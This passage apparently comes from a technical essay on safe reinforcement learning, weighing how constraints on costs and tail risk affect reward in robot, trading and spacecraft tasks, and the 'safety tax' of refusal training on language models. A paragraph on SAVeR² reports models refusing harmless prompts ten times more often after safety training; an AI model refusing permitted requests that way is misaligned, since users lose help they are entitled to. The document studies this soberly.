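The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily each unit of cost counts against reward. After each round of training, λ changes by a small step size times (C(π) − b), but never falls below zero. With a limit of 25, a current cost of 40 and a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls, and if it reaches zero, the agent returns to ordinary training. If λ stays above zero, that is a sign that the limit is restricting the agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may break the limit while λ is still adapting.

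A limit on the average cost also permits rare disasters. A policy that costs nothing in three episodes out of four and 100 in the other meets an average limit of 25. Ying and colleagues instead required the worst fraction α of returns to average at least some level β. In their method, CPPO, an episode with return D contributes to the policy's update as if its return were

D − (λ/α) max(0, q − D)

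where q is a learned estimate of the return at the boundary of the worst fraction. With λ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and q = 0, a return of −10 counts as −15, while a return of 10 still counts as 10. Unlike the usual CVaR training, this lets the agent learn from its successes.

### Gains from limits on tail risk

Ying and colleagues compared CPPO with ordinary PPO on five simulated robots. The table shows the average return and its standard deviation across ten seeds.

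| Task | PPO | CPPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 | +4% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 | +13% |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 | +8% |
| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 | +50% |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 | +15% |

CPPO did better on every task, but by our calculation only the gain on Swimmer is more than twice its standard error. Both agents also had plenty of room for improvement, since the scalar SAC agent in Ding and colleagues' experiments returned more than three times as much as either of them on a HalfCheetah task. An older method that adds a CVaR constraint to basic policy gradients did better than the unconstrained version on three tasks and worse on two.

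The limit was active throughout because Ying and colleagues kept raising it. After each round, they reset β to the average return over a larger share of bad episodes than the limit covers. For example, if the worst tenth of episodes average 100 and the worst fifth average 200, the next limit could require the worst tenth to average 200. The agent therefore has to keep improving its worst episodes, which on these tasks are probably those where the robot falls or barely moves. Fewer falls would also raise the average. These results are weak evidence about fixed safety limits that rule out a dangerous behaviour with high returns.

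*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) applied a similar method to a four-legged robot. It set β to a moving average of the return at the boundary of the worst fraction. This also kept the limit active, because the returns below that boundary average less than the boundary itself. With α = 0.25, the agent learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached about the same return by the end of training.

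In simulation, the agent trained with α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's average return when the robot's speed readings drifted or its commands arrived late, but PPO did best on a slope and when the researchers altered the strength of the joint control. Zeng and Dixit then tested three policies on a real robot. The table gives each policy's reward per second and success rate.

| Surface | Limit on worst 5% | Limit on worst 25% | PPO, no limit |
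|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 1.05, 100% | 1.31, 100% | 1.35, 100% |
| Ramp | 0.95, 55% | 1.32, 70% | 1.18, 30% |
| Turf with hidden cones | 1.01, 85% | 1.14, 60% | 1.09, 55% |

On flat ground, where the agent trained, the limit on the worst 5% reduced the reward by 22% and the limit on the worst 25% reduced it by 3%. On the ramp, the 25% limit more than doubled the success rate and also raised the reward. Zeng and Dixit describe 15 trials per setting, though these percentages fit 20 better. A limit can therefore reduce reward in the conditions an agent trains for and improve performance in others.

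Ying and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. When the environment changes, the loss of return is at most proportional to the gap between the values of the best and worst states, and raising the worst outcomes should narrow that gap. This is consistent with the subset argument, which compares policies in one fixed environment, because the policy with the best average in training may not have the best average in a different environment.

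A stricter limit can also work better than a looser one. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) compared PPO under a CVaR limit on costs with PPO under the usual limit on average cost, in two environments. The CVaR version earned more reward and had lower costs. Both agents had limits, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward either limit sacrificed relative to having none.

### Losses when the limit binds

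Safety benchmarks deliberately create conflicts between reward and cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of such tasks. In some, a robot gets more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost for its speed. In others, it has to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas or knocking over vases. One task makes the limit binding by rewarding the robot for moving along a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area, so the best safe path has to cut across the circle.

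A fair test of how much safety constraints reduce returns on these tasks has to check costs too, because a constrained agent with a high return may have broken the cost limit. *SteinGate* (2026) found that agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier kept operating above the limit. Constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep every policy update within the limit, earned fairly high returns on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but its costs stayed near or above the limit.

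*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with eight environments at three levels, uses unconstrained PPO as a rough guide to the return available when an agent ignores safety. PPO met the cost limit in 25% of cases at the first level, 12% at the second and none at the third. In one environment at each of the first two levels, it had the highest reward of any agent that met the limit. The limit apparently restricted little in those environments, but in most of the others it was binding, or at least hard to meet by accident. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was the only baseline to meet every limit at the second and third levels.

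Researchers usually don't know the best achievable average, so they can't tell how much of a drop in average return comes from the safety constraint and how much from poor learning. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) studies a problem small enough to calculate that best average. A spacecraft has 25 days to inspect satellites or debris, starting at one of five targets. A risky inspection earns a bonus of 2.5 points if it succeeds, but has a 15% chance of failing and losing 8 points. Risky inspections score higher on average than safe ones of the same basic value, so an agent that maximises the average should seek them out.

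The agent used QR-DQN and chose the target that maximised the predicted average return minus a weight times the predicted variance. This penalised variance without setting a limit on it. But any rule requiring the agent to keep its rate of mission losses (missions with a total return below zero) under 12.9% would have forced it to change its policy. Abdin also computed the highest possible average return at each level of variance by checking every possible order of visits.

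| Weight on variance | Average return | Highest possible at the same variance | Mission losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 9.38 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.84 | 8.22 | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.66 | 7.07 | 7.5% |

The most cautious agent reduced mission losses from 12.9% to 7.5%, but its average return fell by 2.30, or about a quarter. The highest possible average at its level of variance fell by 2.31, so almost all of the loss came from the trade-off between average return and variance, not from worse learning. An agent that chose its targets at random averaged 7.01, slightly more than the most cautious agent, but lost 13.1% of its missions.

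*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in simulated trading. It also changes the agent's objective instead of imposing a binding limit. An agent trained to maximise its average profit made 0.524 per session and lost an average of 0.253 in its worst fifth of sessions. An agent trained to improve its results in that worst fifth reduced the loss to 0.215, but its average profit fell by half, to 0.261.

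### The safety tax on language models

For language models, researchers usually ask whether training a model to refuse harmful requests weakens its other abilities. They call the loss an alignment tax or a safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of the alignment tax to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as

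max(0, score before safety training − score after it)

where the score measures performance on harmless reasoning tasks.

Most of these experiments have no explicit limit, but we can still ask whether the safety requirement conflicts with the test. A model could refuse every request for help with a crime and still solve every maths problem, so the requirement isn't binding on a maths test. Any loss on that test comes from how training changes the network. The requirement would be binding on a test of dangerous knowledge, where refusing is the intended result.

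Some measured losses are very large. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. One dataset had short, fixed refusals and the other had long chains of reasoning. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

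| Model | Safety data | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | short refusals | 58.6% | 35.4% | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 | long reasoning | 58.6% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | short refusals | 55.6% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | long reasoning | 55.6% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | short refusals | 49.5% | 34.9% | 29.5% | 1.2% |
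| LIMO | long reasoning | 49.5% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 30.5% |

The average accuracy of s1.1 on GPQA and two maths tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after safety training with short refusals, and to 56.3% after safety training with long reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off when safety training follows reasoning training. The last row of the table doesn't fit that conclusion well, because LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and became no safer. Evidently, some of the training's damage to accuracy came without any gain in safety. The short refusals may also have taught the models to stop reasoning at length, which would hurt them on any hard question.

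*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested this by training on the same short refusals with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In its smallest form, the correction to a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix has 10,000 free numbers instead of 25 million. On models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did but left reasoning close to its original level. Accuracy fell slightly in a few cases, such as the 14-billion model's coding, and rose for the 7-billion model. The large loss of reasoning ability under full training was therefore not a necessary result of teaching the models to refuse harmful requests.

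Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that refusal depends on a few directions in the network, while full training disturbs many more. However, LoRA no longer protected the original ability when they applied it to ordinary instruction-following models. They didn't test whether the models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

SAVeR² is designed to remove the conflict between safety and reasoning during training. It trains on both kinds of problem together and computes the weight change that would improve each. If the safety change would hurt reasoning, SAVeR² removes the part that conflicts. For example, if (1, 0) improves reasoning and (−1, 2) improves safety, it replaces the safety change with (0, 2). This prevents harm to reasoning only to a first approximation, so large steps can still cause some. The table compares SAVeR² with STAR-1, which fine-tunes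 models on examples of safe reasoning. The general score averages five tests of maths, coding and knowledge.

| Parameters | General score before | After STAR-1 | After SAVeR² | Safety score before | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 | 60.8 | 94.3 |

(The paper prints 65.8 for the largest model's original safety score, but the eight results behind it average 60.8.)

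STAR-1 lowered average scores by 2 to 5 points, while SAVeR² lowered the middle model's average by less than a point and did not lower the others. For DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Some individual scores changed more than the averages, and on one coding test the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. SAVeR² also trained on maths and coding problems, which may have offset losses elsewhere.

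A model may also start refusing harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. The original model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After SAVeR² training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when the training included harmless examples. A user would experience these refusals as a loss of capability even if the model's maths scores were unchanged.

How much capability a model loses also depends on the amount and timing of training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human preferences about helpfulness. The model's average score on five general tests fell from 76.9 to 71.5 when it trained on all the data, but only to 74.8 when it trained on a random subset. By our calculation, training on the subset produced 84% of the improvement in helpfulness and 39% of the drop in test scores.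 *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead added alignment data during a model's original training. Average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 points, perhaps partly because the order of the training data had changed.

The safety tax on reasoning tests varies from about 30 points to nothing, depending mostly on how researchers train the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, but the later results don't support "inevitably". On the reverse effect, of reasoning training on safety, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning without making models less safe.

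### Do better critics make safety cheaper?

Distributional critics can raise average returns and also predict risks, but predicting a risk doesn't restrict behaviour. However well a C51 agent predicts breakdowns, it will still take the train over a 19-minute walk. To make the agent safer, someone has to add a limit or change the objective, and the subset argument then applies as before. The gains from distributional critics therefore don't show that safety limits have little effect on capability.

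Predicting a distribution can also improve an agent's performance when the distribution is no use for forecasting risk. HL-Gauss scored higher than C51 on Atari, even though the researcher sets the width of its target distributions by hand instead of basing it on how much returns vary. If a safety limit on CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, relied on that critic, the train and an 18-minute walk would count as equally safe when the commuter sets off.

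The gains from limits don't depend on distributional critics. Both CPPO and Zeng and Dixit's agent used ordinary scalar critics and estimated the tail of the return distribution from sampled episodes. Zeng and Dixit also tested an agent with a quantile critic, but that agent maximised CVaR directly and tended to learn less from its successes.

Developers who don't want a safety limit can also use a better critic. Suppose an agent with a scalar critic earns 100 without a limit and 90 with one, and a distributional critic raises both by 20%, to 120 and 108. The constrained agent now beats the old unconstrained one, so a paper could truthfully report that a safe agent outperformed the standard method. But the limit now reduces returns by 12 instead of 10, so a developer who cares only about returns has slightly more reason to remove it.

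### How accurate are the predicted tails?

A tail limit based on a critic is only as reliable as the critic's predictions of rare outcomes. If those predictions are well calibrated, about 5% of returns fall below the predicted 5% level. The predicted average can be accurate even when the predicted tails are not, and an agent that acts only on the average does not need accurate tails.

Quantile critics can miss rare events. Suppose the train breaks down on 8% of days instead of 20%. At the third station, the return is then −20 on 8% of days and −5 otherwise. A critic with five outputs has its lowest level at 10%, so all five settle at −5. The critic therefore estimates that the worst fifth of returns average −5, when they actually average −11. With 200 outputs, as in QR-DQN, the lowest level is 0.25%, so the critic can still miss events rarer than that. Bootstrapping adds other errors because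 quantiles are not Bellman closed.

Published checks of tail predictions seem to be scarce. In their trading simulation, Han and colleagues compared their critic with simulated outcomes from three starting states. Their critic doesn't output a distribution. It estimates

v + E[max(0, Y − v)] / 0.2

where Y is the total loss and v is a threshold. The lowest value of this curve over all thresholds is the average loss in the worst fifth of sessions. The critic's curves closely matched the simulated ones, which is encouraging. But each session had only five steps, and three states are far too few to show that a critic is reliable across a whole task.

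Testing predictions of rare outcomes takes a lot of data. If a disaster happens on average once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test episodes will include none. A critic trained in simulation can also be perfectly calibrated there and wrong about the real world. The calibration results for language models in *Start Classifying* don't show whether a critic predicts rare outcomes accurately, because they are about the chance of a right answer, which is the average return when rewards are 0 or 1.

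### The best case for the optimistic view

A critic that learns the true return distribution could still make safety limits easier to add. A developer who already uses one for its higher returns has most of what is needed to limit tail risk. Better risk estimates could also avoid unnecessary caution. Suppose at most one episode in 20 may have a safety cost above 25, and the costs of two policies follow bell curves with standard deviations of 2 and 10. The steadier policy can have an average cost of up to 21.7, while the more variable one has to stay below 8.6. An agent that can't tell them apart would have to hold both to 8.6, and would probably get lower returns.

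*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Its agent combines SAC with a quantile critic, a Lagrange multiplier and a running total of past rewards and costs. The agent penalises only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget. It matched or beat earlier constrained agents on six Safety-Gymnasium speed tasks, and beat them by a large margin on all 16 navigation tasks. The budget is an input to the policy, so a user can tighten or loosen it without retraining the agent.

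The researchers also compared two versions of the agent on a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals. One version limited only the average cost and often exceeded the budget, sometimes by more than double. The other penalised excess cost and almost eliminated the overruns, with a relatively small reduction in return. The limit did hold down the agent's return, which rose whenever the researchers increased the budget.

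These results show that a constrained agent with a distributional critic can work very well, but they don't isolate the critic's effect, because the earlier agents differed in other ways too. A critic that predicts only rewards would also be of little use here if crashes or injuries are counted separately from reward. It would have to learn the distribution of those harms as well, which brings back some of the extra work that the optimistic view hopes to avoid. To measure what the critic contributes, researchers could train the same agent with a scalar and a distributional critic, each with and without the limit, and compare how much the limit reduces return for each critic.
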